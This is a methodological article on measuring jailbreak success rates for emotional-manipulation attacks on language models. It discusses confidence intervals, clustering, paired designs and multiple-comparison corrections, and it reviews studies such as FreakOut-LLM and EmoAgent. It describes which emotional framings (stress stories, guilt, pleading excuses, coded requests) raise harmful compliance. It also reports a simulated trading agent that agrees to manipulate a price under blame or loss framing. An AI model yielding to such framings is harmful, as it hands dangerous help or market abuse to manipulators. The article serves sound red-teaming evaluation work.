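| Fictional scenes | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (up to 25 responses) | 16% (up to five responses) |

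Rewriting went from 32 points ahead of the fictional scenes to 50 points behind. The revised test allowed each attack at most five responses, but it also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which limited the prompts it could find. The reversal reflects changes in both the search and the number of attempts, and it comes from a single run on 50 requests. The fictional scenes' rise from 32% to 66% is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have given 85%, so the lower figure suggests that success was concentrated in some of the requests.

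He and colleagues found that changing only the number of attempts reversed which of two attacks had the higher success rate. They tested both attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests and recorded how many requests had succeeded after each call to the target model. After five calls, an attack that uses a second language model to improve its prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random changes. After 100 calls, the attack using random changes was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where an attack using small random changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

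Which attack in such a pair is better depends on the number of attempts. Reporting the success rate at each number of attempts shows where the order changes.

### When an attack has many versions

An emotional attack usually has many versions, because a tester can vary the emotion, the story and the wording. Researchers often report only the most successful one. In Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a paper separate from the MLCommons benchmark, the authors propose two measures to report alongside it:

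- *Variant Sensitivity* = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate
- *Union Coverage* = requests that succeed with at least one version / all requests

Suppose a tester sends ten requests with each of three emotional wordings, and gets one response to each prompt.

| Wording | Requests that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Guilt | 4, 5 | 20% |
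| Grief | 1, 6, 7 | 30% |

The best rate is 40% and the mean is 30%, so Variant Sensitivity is (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25. A value of zero would mean all the wordings worked equally well, and a value near 1 would mean the best one worked far more often than average. Seven of the ten requests succeeded with at least one wording, so Union Coverage is 70%. A developer who saw only the 40% for fear wouldn't know that three more requests were vulnerable to guilt or grief.

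Maple and colleagues tested two existing attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. In the first, a second language model revises the prompt over one, two or three rounds, following one of three templates: role-play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. On Mistral 7B, the best of the nine versions succeeded 69% of the time and the mean was 39.7%, which gives a Variant Sensitivity of 0.425. At least one version succeeded on 88% of the requests, a measure called Union Coverage. The second attack teaches the model a code and sends the request in that code. Its best version succeeded 81% of the time on Mistral 7B, but the mean over 36 versions was only 15.9%. At least one version succeeded on every request.

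Maple and colleagues conclude that different versions work on different requests. That may be true, but Union Coverage is also a kind of any-of-K rate, because each version adds another attempt. After one round of revision, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If those successes were unrelated to each other, the share of requests with at least one would be

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%

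and the reported figure is 48%. Three attempts with the best template alone could have reached as much as 56%, if all the requests were equally difficult. Maple and colleagues didn't run any template three times, so their results can't show how much of the extra coverage came from using different templates and how much from trying again. A test of emotional wordings needs that control before it can claim that fear and guilt expose different weaknesses.

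Variant Sensitivity has a different limitation because it depends on which versions the tester includes. In the invented example, adding a fourth wording that never works would raise it from 0.25 to 0.44, even if the other three worked as well as before. In the coded attack, 15 of the 36 versions never succeeded on Mistral 7B, and leaving them out would lower Variant Sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.66. The measure is informative only with a full list of the versions tested, which Maple and colleagues also ask researchers to publish.

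A tester who picks the most successful wording and reports its success rate on the same requests used to pick it will probably overstate that rate. Suppose 30 emotional wordings each have a true success rate of 2%, and the tester tries each one once on each of 100 requests. If the results are independent, there is about a 79% chance that at least one wording succeeds on five or more requests. The tester could then report a "best emotional prompt" with a success rate of at least 5%, more than double its true rate. Testing the chosen wording on new requests would remove this bias.

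### Two conditions for a valid comparison

A measured success rate is an estimate of a *target quantity*, the true rate that the tester wants to know. That quantity depends on the definition of success, the kind of requests, the attack, the model's settings and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs support a conclusion about models or attacks if they meet two conditions:

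1. The target quantities are comparable, so that the difference between them would answer the question even if both were known exactly.
2. Each ASR is an accurate measurement of its own target quantity.

The 89% and 31% fail the first condition, because a rate that counts success on any of 392 attempts isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate, however accurate the judge or large the set of requests. The rates on Chu and colleagues' 160 requests fail the second condition, because they count answers to some harmless requests as successes.

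Comparing attack success rates between two models requires the same requests, number of attempts and relevant settings for both, and a judge that is about equally accurate on each. How the prompts were developed also matters. If a tester revises guilt-based prompts until they work on one model and then sends them to another, the second model's rate measures how well the attack transfers. That model may look safer only because nobody tuned the prompts against it. To avoid this, a tester could write the prompts without using either model, or put the same effort into tuning them for each.

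To compare attacks fairly, the tester has to use the same requests and the same number of attempts for each attack, and choose which version of each to report in the same way. The number of attempts can easily become unequal. FreakOut-LLM, which placed stressful stories before requests, had five stress scenarios and two neutral ones. If every prompt succeeded 2% of the time regardless of emotion, counting the requests that succeeded under at least one scenario would give success rates of up to 9.6% for stress and 4.0% for neutral text. Kuznetsov and colleagues avoided this problem by counting responses rather than requests.

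Zeng and colleagues' 92% success rate for persuasion allowed up to 400 attempts per request, so comparing it with FreakOut-LLM's 2.61% for stress doesn't show that persuasion is 35 times as effective. If every request had a 2.61% chance of success on each attempt, 400 attempts would bring the rate close to 100%.

Comparing success rates between types of harm can also mislead. If an emotional appeal succeeds on 30% of requests about fraud and 10% of requests about weapons, the model may be weaker on fraud, or the tester may have written milder fraud requests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that existing tests have no principled way to make requests from different categories equally difficult. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets represented the harmful requests that real users send, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails in actual use. Comparing how much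 the emotional appeal raises the success rate above the baseline in each category helps somewhat, although very mild or very extreme requests leave little room for any effect.

Suppose the same emotional prompts, tested the same way, succeed 12% of the time on one version of a model and 4% on its successor. The newer model may have been trained on those requests. If so, the 4% measures how well it handles familiar requests, and new requests of the same kind might succeed more often. The tester can check by writing new requests and stories and running them on both versions, if the older one is still available. If the judge has also changed, the new judge should rescore the saved responses from the first test.

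The procedure does not always have to be identical either. A comparison of emotional appeals in English and French has to use different texts, but it needs the same definitions of an emotional appeal and of a success in both languages.

### Absolute and relative effects

Even a valid comparison can have two answers, depending on how the tester measures the change. FreakOut-LLM tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Medium 3.1 with the same requests and stories, collecting one response to each prompt. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Kuznetsov and colleagues published.

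| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Medium 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with neutral text | 67 of 1,040 (6.44%) | 9 of 1,040 (0.87%) |
| Successes with stressful text | 226 of 2,600 (8.69%) | 59 of 2,600 (2.27%) |
| Increase in percentage points | 2.25 | 1.40 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.35 | 2.62 |
| Odds ratio | 1.38 | 2.66 |

Stress added about 225 successes per 10,000 harmful requests on Llama and 140 on Mistral, so its effect in percentage points was larger on Llama. The odds ratio was larger for Mistral, whose success rate more than doubled while Llama's rose by about a third.

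The two measures conflict because the models started from different baselines. If stress had multiplied Llama's odds of success by 2.66, as it did Mistral's, Llama's rate would have risen 9 points to 15.5%. If it had multiplied Mistral's odds by only 1.38, Mistral's rate would have risen by about 0.3 points. A small rise in percentage points can mean that a model resists emotional text well, or only that it rarely complied without it.

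Among the ten models, Llama ranks second by percentage points and eighth by odds ratio. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks eighth by percentage points and third by odds ratio because its success rate rose from 0.19% to 0.42%, which is only about two extra successes per thousand requests. The intervals are too wide to establish either ranking firmly.

A ratio of rates can also rank effects differently depending on whether the tester counts successes or failures. By the ratio of success rates, stress affected Mistral more than Llama. But the failure rate fell by 2.4% of its starting value on Llama and by 1.4% on Mistral, so by the ratio of failure rates, stress affected Llama more. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures instead of successes only changes 2.66 to 1 / 2.66, which is the same effect in the opposite direction.

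For a company deciding whether to put a model in a crisis-support service, the percentage-point increase and the total rate under stress are more useful. Both were higher for Llama. A researcher asking whether one model's refusals are more sensitive to emotion than another's needs a measure that allows for the models' different baselines. The odds ratio is a reasonable choice, although emotional text may not multiply a model's odds by the same amount at every baseline.

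### Choosing a measure

The any-of-K rate is appropriate when an attacker needs only one harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if all K attempts succeed. For a request with success probability p, the chance of this is p^K. An attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row, so this measure shows how reliable an attack is. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success less weight the more steps it took, down to a minimum of 0.8. This rewards efficient attacks, but readers can't tell from the score alone how many requests succeeded.

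| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does a single attempt succeed? | One-shot rate |
| How many requests can a persistent attacker get answered? | Any-of-K rate, with K stated |
| How dependable is the attack? | Share of requests for which all K attempts succeed |
| Does emotion add anything to repeated attempts? | Any-of-K rates for emotional and plain requests, with the same K |
| Is the best emotional wording typical of the others? | Variant Sensitivity |
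| How many requests are vulnerable to at least one wording? | Union Coverage, compared with repeating one wording as often |
| How many extra harmful answers does emotion cause? | Percentage-point difference |
| How strongly does emotion affect a model, given its baseline? | Odds ratio, with both rates |

If testers publish the verdict on every response, along with its request, wording and attempt number, readers can calculate any of these measures and compare the results with another study's using the same measure.

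## What a small test can show

Even a clearly defined success rate can come from very few responses. Failure-First, a research group that also sells AI safety services, reports in a short summary that emotional manipulation attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time across six models, and 71.4% of the time in one scenario. The 22.0% figure comes from 41 graded responses. The group adds in a companion summary that the scenarios involved robots.

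Neither summary gives the number of successes, but the percentages are enough to work it out. A 22.0% success rate across 41 attempts must mean 9 successes. The 71.4% must be 5 out of 7, because the next equivalent fraction, 10 out of 14, would require more than 9 successes. The attacks therefore succeeded 4 times out of 34 in all the other scenarios combined.

*The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), the group's annual report, states that it makes no claims based on fewer than 20 samples. The 71.4% figure is based on well under 20.

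### How uncertain is 22%?

The most common 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. It works badly on small tests. For 5 successes out of 7, it runs from 38% to 105%. If no attempt succeeds, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work.

The *Wilson score interval* avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

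[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 successes out of 41, this is (0.266 ± 0.135) / 1.094, or 12% to 37%.

| Failure-First result | Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 9 of 41 | 22.0% | 12% to 37% |
| Highest scenario | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | 36% to 92% |
| All other scenarios | 4 of 34 | 11.8% | 5% to 27% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 cases, the common 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated confidence even on very small samples. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but jailbreak rates are often near zero, where the common interval performs worst. If an attack truly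 succeeds 2% of the time, 44% of tests with 41 cases will have no successes, and the common interval will have zero width.

The range of 12% to 37% covers only chance variation in 41 independent responses. It doesn't cover the definition of success, and the 22.0% is what Failure-First calls a "broad" rate, which counts partial compliance. In the group's larger collection, according to Wedd, counting partial compliance raised the success rate from 27.2% to 43.5%. The range also doesn't cover judge error, which can be far larger than chance error. The usual standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) ignores the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller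 than a standard error that included them, so intervals that included both would be two to three times as wide.

The summaries also give no baseline rate or control condition. Even a perfectly precise 22% wouldn't show that emotion had any effect.

### Why the highest scenario looks too high

The 71.4% figure is also the highest of several results, so it is biased upward in the same way as the success rate of a tester's best emotional wording. With only a few responses per scenario, the bias can be large.

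Suppose a test has six scenarios with seven responses each, and every scenario has a true success rate of 22%. The highest of the six measured rates will average 43%. In about 70% of such tests, at least one scenario will have three or more successes out of seven.

A result of five out of seven is harder to explain as luck. In this invented test, at least one scenario would do that well only about 4% of the time, so the Failure-First scenario may be more effective than the others. But its true rate is probably lower than 71.4%, and finding out how much lower would require new responses to that scenario.

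Larger tests have the same problem in a milder form. Maple and colleagues tried 36 versions of a coded attack on 100 requests and measured a best rate of 17% on Llama 3.1 8B and a mean of 2.7%. Much of that gap must be real, since an attack with a true rate of 2.7% would rarely succeed on 17 of 100 requests by chance.

### When nothing succeeds

A tester who sees no successes in 41 responses can't conclude that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)^41. This chance falls to 5% when p is 7.0%, so any true rate up to about 7% is reasonably compatible with the result. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 7.3% here. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 8.6%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

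| Responses, all failures | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to claims about single models. Forty-one responses from six models is about seven per model, so even if a model refused every time, the attack's true success rate against it could be one in three.

A hundred refusals are much better evidence, but they don't rule out small effects. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models on 100 jailbreak prompts, and four of the models refused all of them. Each of the four could have a true attack success rate of up to 3%, which is higher than FreakOut-LLM's average under stress.

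### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing two rates takes more cases than measuring one. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two independent groups and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the number of cases needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

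The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many cases.

| True success rates | Independent cases per condition |
|---|---|
| 22% and 12% | about 220 |
| 2.61% and 1.58% (FreakOut-LLM, stress and neutral) | about 3,000 |

With only 41 cases per condition, a test would have about a 23% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 22% and 12%. The chance of detecting a difference would reach 80% if the emotional prompts succeeded about 38% of the time instead of 22%.

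A small test that does find a significant difference will also tend to exaggerate it. If the control prompts succeed 5 times out of 41 (12%), the emotional prompts must succeed at least 13 times (32%) for the difference to be significant. When the true difference is 10 points, a tester would see either a non-significant result or a difference of about 20 points. If only significant results get published, the effect will appear about twice as large as it is.

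Testers can do these calculations with software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes how many items a test needs for 80% power and can run simulations when the items aren't independent.

### Many responses from few scenarios

FreakOut-LLM had 26,000 responses under stress and 10,400 with neutral text, far more than the 3,000 per condition in the table. But the table assumes independent cases, and those responses came from only five stress scenarios and two neutral ones. That makes it a small test if the results are meant to describe stress in general rather than these particular scenarios.

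*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. The same distinction applies to priming texts. Thousands of responses are good evidence of whether these five stress stories raise the success rate compared with these two neutral texts. But for the question of whether stressful text in general has this effect, the sample is only five stories and two neutral texts, however many responses each received.

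A *permutation test* at the level of scenarios shows the limit. The tester calculates one success rate per scenario, removes the labels, and lists all 21 ways to call five of the seven scenarios "stress" and the other two "neutral". If the labels made no difference, each way would be equally likely, so even a perfect separation between the groups can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 4.8%. FreakOut-LLM reaches that limit on the five downloadable models, where every stress scenario had a higher success rate than both neutral ones. The test that Kuznetsov and colleagues used treats every response as independent, and it gives a p-value of about 3 in a billion for the full comparison on all ten models.

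Including the six relaxation scenarios can strengthen the test. In the short versions used for the main comparison, each had a lower success rate on the downloadable models than any stress scenario. The highest rate among the eight unstressful scenarios was 2.73%, and the lowest among the five stress scenarios was 3.23%. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios out of thirteen, and only one selects the five with the highest rates, so the p-value falls to 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

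That is good evidence that the stress texts differ from the others by more than the usual variation between texts. But it compares stress with everything else instead of with neutral text, which is a slightly different question from the original one. It also doesn't show whether the difference comes from distress or from the danger that all five stress stories describe, since nobody assigned the label "stress" to these texts at random.

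### The design effect

When responses come in groups, such as all the responses to one story, statisticians call the groups clusters. Responses in a cluster tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent case would. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two responses from the same cluster. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

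The test battery with ten stories for each emotion had 900 responses to each story, or 9,000 per emotion. If ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 899 × 0.01, or about 10, so those 9,000 responses give about as much information as 900 independent ones. Collecting more responses to the same ten stories would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent responses can't exceed the number of stories divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Adding ten new stories would raise that limit to 2,000.

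For FreakOut-LLM, the differences between the five stress stories on the downloadable models suggest a ρ of roughly 0.0005, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. Even this small ρ gives a design effect of about 3.6, because each story in the main comparison was used with 5,200 requests. The 26,000 stress responses therefore carry about as much information as 7,200 independent ones. The test statistic for stress against neutral text falls from 5.9 to 3.1, which would still be significant by the usual standard. However, an estimate of ρ from five stories could easily be several times too high or too low.

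Ordinary benchmarks show losses of a similar size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error, which is the correct one, was about three times the unclustered one. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9 and 3.6.

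### How pairing helps

Sending the same requests under both conditions keeps a comparison fair, and it also makes it more precise, because differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel out. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between a request's outcomes under the two conditions. If r is 0.5, a tester needs about 110 requests to separate 22% from 12%, each sent once with the emotional text and once with the control. With separate requests for each condition, the same test needs about 220 for each.

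FreakOut-LLM used the same 520 requests under every scenario, but the published significance test treats the conditions as unpaired, which makes the effect look less certain than it is. The test also ignores the clustering of results by story, which makes the effect look more certain than it is, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

Pairing the requests doesn't control for differences between stories, so the stories have to be paired too, like the emotional and calm versions in the test battery. A permutation test can then swap the two labels within each pair. Five pairs give 32 arrangements, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. With six pairs the lowest is 0.031, but only if all six differ in the same direction. With ten pairs, counting how many stories worked better in their emotional version gives p = 0.02 even if one of the ten worked better in its calm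 version.

### A test that resamples whole episodes

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) is a study of a simulated trading agent, and its unit of analysis was chosen more carefully than most. The study was still in progress when last updated in November 2026. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at one bank, and another bank's agent asked it to help manipulate the price. Each episode contained 58 messages from the other bank, six of which were scored requests to push the price. The messages were either neutral or framed around a loss, a gain, blame or credit. This isn't a jailbreak test in the usual sense, but the blame messages resemble emotional appeals that use guilt.

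The agent traded in the requested direction in response to 5% of the neutral requests, 25% of the loss-framed ones and 33% of those that used blame. Each condition had ten episodes of six requests. Requests within an episode aren't independent, because the model reads its own earlier replies before each decision. Margolin therefore shuffled whole episodes between conditions to test significance, and resampled whole episodes to calculate confidence intervals. The effects of loss (p = 0.007) and blame (p = 0.0003) were both significant.

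Margolin also noted that, with ten episodes per condition, the test could detect only differences of about 25 points or more between single conditions. Gain framing raised the rate from 5% to 10%, which wasn't significant, but a test this small had little chance of detecting a five-point effect.

A smaller run on another model, Ministral 3 14B, shows why the analysis should account for episodes. The model completed five neutral episodes with identical inputs and six requests each. It complied with five requests in one episode, three in another, and none in the remaining three. Its compliance rate was therefore 8 out of 30, or 27%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 44% if the requests are independent. But the correlation within episodes (ρ) is about 0.58, which gives a design effect of 3.9. The 30 requests therefore provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval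 widens to roughly 8% to 61%.

Treating episodes as the unit doesn't always widen an interval. For loss framing on Gemma, resampling episodes gave an interval of 15% to 33%, slightly narrower than the Wilson interval of 16% to 37% on 60 requests. This is partly because the episodes were alike, with most of the agent's cooperation coming at the first two requests. The small number of episodes may also have contributed, since Bowyer and colleagues found in their simulations that resampling only ten units tends to make intervals too narrow.

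Within each condition, the ten episodes used the same messages and market history and differed only in the model's random choices. The result from shuffling episodes is therefore strong evidence about those particular loss-framed messages, but much weaker evidence about loss framing in general.

### Mixed models and cluster resampling

Two methods can account for stories and requests together. The first is a *mixed model*, which NIST recommends that testers consider:

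log-odds of success = a + b × emotion + request effect + story effect

The variable "emotion" is 1 for an emotional text and 0 for a control, so b is the logarithm of the odds ratio for emotion. The statistical model treats request effects and story effects as random draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each from the data. If stories vary a lot, the interval for b widens. When each situation has an emotional and a calm version, the model should also let the effect of emotion differ between situations. Otherwise, the interval will be too narrow if emotion works better in some stories than in others. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models often gave more precise estimates than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

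*Cluster resampling* assumes less. The tester randomly draws as many whole stories as the original test had, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between conditions. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

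Neither method can make up for too few scenarios. If a tester resamples two neutral texts, half of the draws contain the same text twice, so the interval depends almost entirely on how much the two texts differ. With a mixed model, the tester must either estimate the variation among neutral texts from that one difference or assume that neutral texts vary as much as stress texts do. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also need a reasonable number of clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them were too narrow on small tests. Bayesian methods did better in their simulations, but with two texts the result would depend heavily on the tester's prior assumptions.

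A tester in that position should report the success rate for each scenario and limit the conclusion to the texts tested, but writing more stories is the better remedy.

Before trusting any of these methods, the tester can try it on data with no true effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For a priming test, the tester could split the neutral stories into two random groups many times and compare the two groups each time. A sound method should show a significant difference in only about 5% of the splits.

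### Ten models, ten chances to be wrong

Testing several models makes a significant result more likely to appear by chance, as does comparing several emotions. With ten independent tests and no real effect, the probability that at least one result falls below p = 0.05 is 40%.

Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't correct their five significant results for the number of models, but readers can do so from the published intervals. Dividing the logarithm of each odds ratio by its standard error, which can be calculated from the interval, gives a z-score and from that a p-value. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten models, this is the same as requiring an uncorrected p < 0.005 for each.

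| Target model | Odds ratio for stress | p-value | p-value after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.09 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2.66 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.38 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Command R7B | 1.75 | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.17 | 0.045 | 0.45 |

Only the result for Qwen3-8B remains significant. Mistral Medium 3.1 is borderline, since directly comparing its two success rates gives p = 0.0047, just under the threshold.

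Bonferroni is a strict correction. *evalci* offers two alternatives and applies them to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer to leave out. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step, but here it gives the same result as Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and it would count the results for both Qwen3-8B and Mistral as significant. Either method is reasonable if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

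The correction doesn't rule out an effect of stress on the other models. Five or more significant results out of ten would be extremely unlikely if stress had no effect on any model, and nine of the ten odds ratios were above 1. The evidence that stress affected at least one model is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular model except Qwen3-8B. However, the ten results aren't fully independent, because every model saw the same stories. If the two neutral texts happened to produce unusually few successes, stress would appear to increase attack success on all ten models.

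Pratap and colleagues made more comparisons, testing five defences against single-message jailbreaks on six models, and state that they didn't adjust for the 30 combinations. The largest increase in attack success was on Phi-4, from 24 to 38 out of 100, with a defence that scrambles some of the characters in a prompt. Treated as independent samples, these counts give p = 0.03. With 30 comparisons and no real effects, one or two results that strong would be expected by chance. Both rates came from the same 100 prompts, so a paired analysis could show whether the increase is real.

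### "Not significant" does not mean resistant

The data can't show whether GPT-5 mini's safety training partly resists emotional manipulation, as Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest it may. GPT-5 mini was one of the models with no significant effect of stress, but it gave only nine harmful answers in the comparison, two with neutral text and seven under stress. Its odds ratio was 1.40, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 6.75, which includes both no effect and the 3.09 measured on Qwen3-8B.

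To claim that one model is more sensitive than another, a tester has to compare the two effects directly. The log odds ratios for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 mini differ by 0.79, with a standard error of 0.86, which gives z = 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.36. The data therefore don't reliably show that the two effects differ, even though one is clearly significant and the other isn't.

A standard test of whether the odds ratios of all ten models vary by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.3. The results are consistent with a single odds ratio of about 1.6 for every model, including those that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe as unaffected. The models may still differ, but the experiment had too few successful attacks on the safer ones to detect it.

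Evidence of resistance requires an *equivalence test*. The tester decides in advance on the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. For GPT-5 mini, the result depends on whether the tester measures the effect as a difference in success rates or as a ratio of odds. The attack success rate under stress was 0.27%, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is below 0.6%. On these stories, stress therefore can't plausibly have added as much as one harmful answer per hundred requests, but it may have multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by more than six.

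## Drawing conclusions from a handful of studies

The upper limit on stress's effect on GPT-5 mini applies only to the stories used in FreakOut-LLM. No single experiment can show whether that limit would hold for other stories or for the next model. Combining several experiments helps only if they measured the same thing.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"Emotional jailbreaks work" can mean at least four things.

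| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An emotional prompt has worked once | One verified transcript |
| Emotional prompts work at a given rate on a given model | A defined set of cases, a judge with known error rates, and a confidence interval |
| Emotion causes the successes | A higher success rate than a matched control, over many scenarios |
| Models in general are vulnerable | A similar difference on many models, found by independent studies |

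To verify a transcript, someone has to confirm that the named model produced it and that the answer would help with the harmful request. The model should also refuse the same request without the jailbreak, since otherwise the transcript doesn't show that the jailbreak worked. A single verified success refutes the claim that a model never answers such requests, and a developer can start work on a fix without knowing how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof". Published accounts by red-teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) are evidence of this kind. They include the list of tactics in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which covers emotional appeals and manipulation.

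A published transcript of a jailbreak doesn't show how often the attack works, because the person who published it may have succeeded on the first attempt or the thousandth. Even a measured success rate doesn't show that the emotional content caused the model to comply. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.69% of harmful requests after FreakOut-LLM's stress stories and 6.44% after the neutral texts, so it would probably have given most of those answers without any stress.

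A causal finding from one model may not hold for another. Miao and colleagues tested an added instruction meant to stop models from refusing harmless emotional requests. It lowered the refusal rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 21.35% to 15.10% but raised it on Qwen3-8B from 22.91% to 41.15%.

Papers often move from a narrow claim to a broader one without new evidence. Xun and colleagues write that their results on four commercial models show the threat generalizes, even to models with advanced safety training. Four models from three companies are a small sample, and on one of them, o4-mini, the data are compatible with emotion having no effect.

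### The published figures side by side

The table gives the main published success rates for emotional prompts that come with enough detail to compare, plus Failure-First's, which doesn't.

| Source | Reported rate | What the rate measures | Control | Attempts | Judge | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 0.52% | Harmful requests answered after a distressed opening statement | Calm opening statement: 1.56% | One response per request | Automated evaluator | Qwen3-8B |
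| Kuznetsov and colleagues | 2.61% | Harmful requests answered after a stress story in the system prompt | Neutral text: 1.58% | One response per request and story | HarmBench classifier | Ten text models |
| Feng and colleagues | 16.9% | Unsafe responses to very angry speech | Neutral speech: 3.3% | One recording per request, emotion and intensity | GPT-4o | MiniCPM-o-2.6, one of ten audio models |
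| Failure-First | 22.0% | Full or partial compliance in robot scenarios | None | 41 responses in all | Not stated in the summary | Six models |
| Xun and colleagues | 48.4% | Requests with images answered after a pleading excuse | Unemotional excuse: 29.2% | One rewrite per request and style | Llama Guard 3 8B | Four commercial models |
| Xun and colleagues | 88.1% | The same | Unemotional excuse: 64.4% | The same | Llama Guard 3 8B | Eight open models |

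The simple average of the six rates is about 30%, but it doesn't describe any particular model, attack or set of requests. Weighting each rate by its number of responses wouldn't help, because the result would mainly reflect the studies with the most responses.

Much of the gap between 2% and 88% has nothing to do with emotion. With no attack, the models in FreakOut-LLM answered 1.81% of requests, while the open models in the EmoAgent experiment answered 35.1%. Xun and colleagues used a different judge, models that read images, and requests that included financial, legal and health advice, so their success rates would have been far higher even if emotion had no effect in either experiment.

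Matching figures can be just as misleading. Liu and Lin's multi-turn attack averages 88.1%, the same figure as EmoAgent's, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different quantities.

Some of the rates are also based on very few successes. Miao and colleagues' 0.52% is the average over three collections of requests, two of which had no successes. The published figures imply that Qwen3-8B answered one of 128 harmful requests in the distressed version and two or three in the calm version. The 16.9% for angry speech is for one emotion at one intensity on one model, in an experiment where the average effect over all ten models was close to zero.

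### What formal pooling would require

*Meta-analysis*, the statistical method for combining studies, combines effects rather than raw success rates, so each study needs a comparison with a control, such as an odds ratio. The rates in the table give odds ratios of 1.67 for FreakOut-LLM, about 2.3 for EmoAgent on the commercial models and about 4.1 for EmoAgent on the open ones. For Qwen3-8B in Miao and colleagues' experiment, the odds ratio is about 0.5 (95% interval 0.04 to 5.5) if the calm version had two successes.

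These numbers are closer together than the raw rates, but they measure different effects. FreakOut-LLM compares a story about danger with a neutral text, while EmoAgent compares an excuse written in an emotional style with the same excuse in an ordinary style. A pooled estimate would not measure either effect. A sensible meta-analysis would pool priming studies and studies of emotional appeals separately.

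Combining results across studies also requires comparable measures of the effect. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that unpleasant emotion reduced the probability of a safety risk by 52.7% compared with a neutral state, which appears to contradict FreakOut-LLM. But its emotional states are points on numerical scales, and it gives the change in relative terms. A 52.7% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to 1%, which would give different odds ratios.

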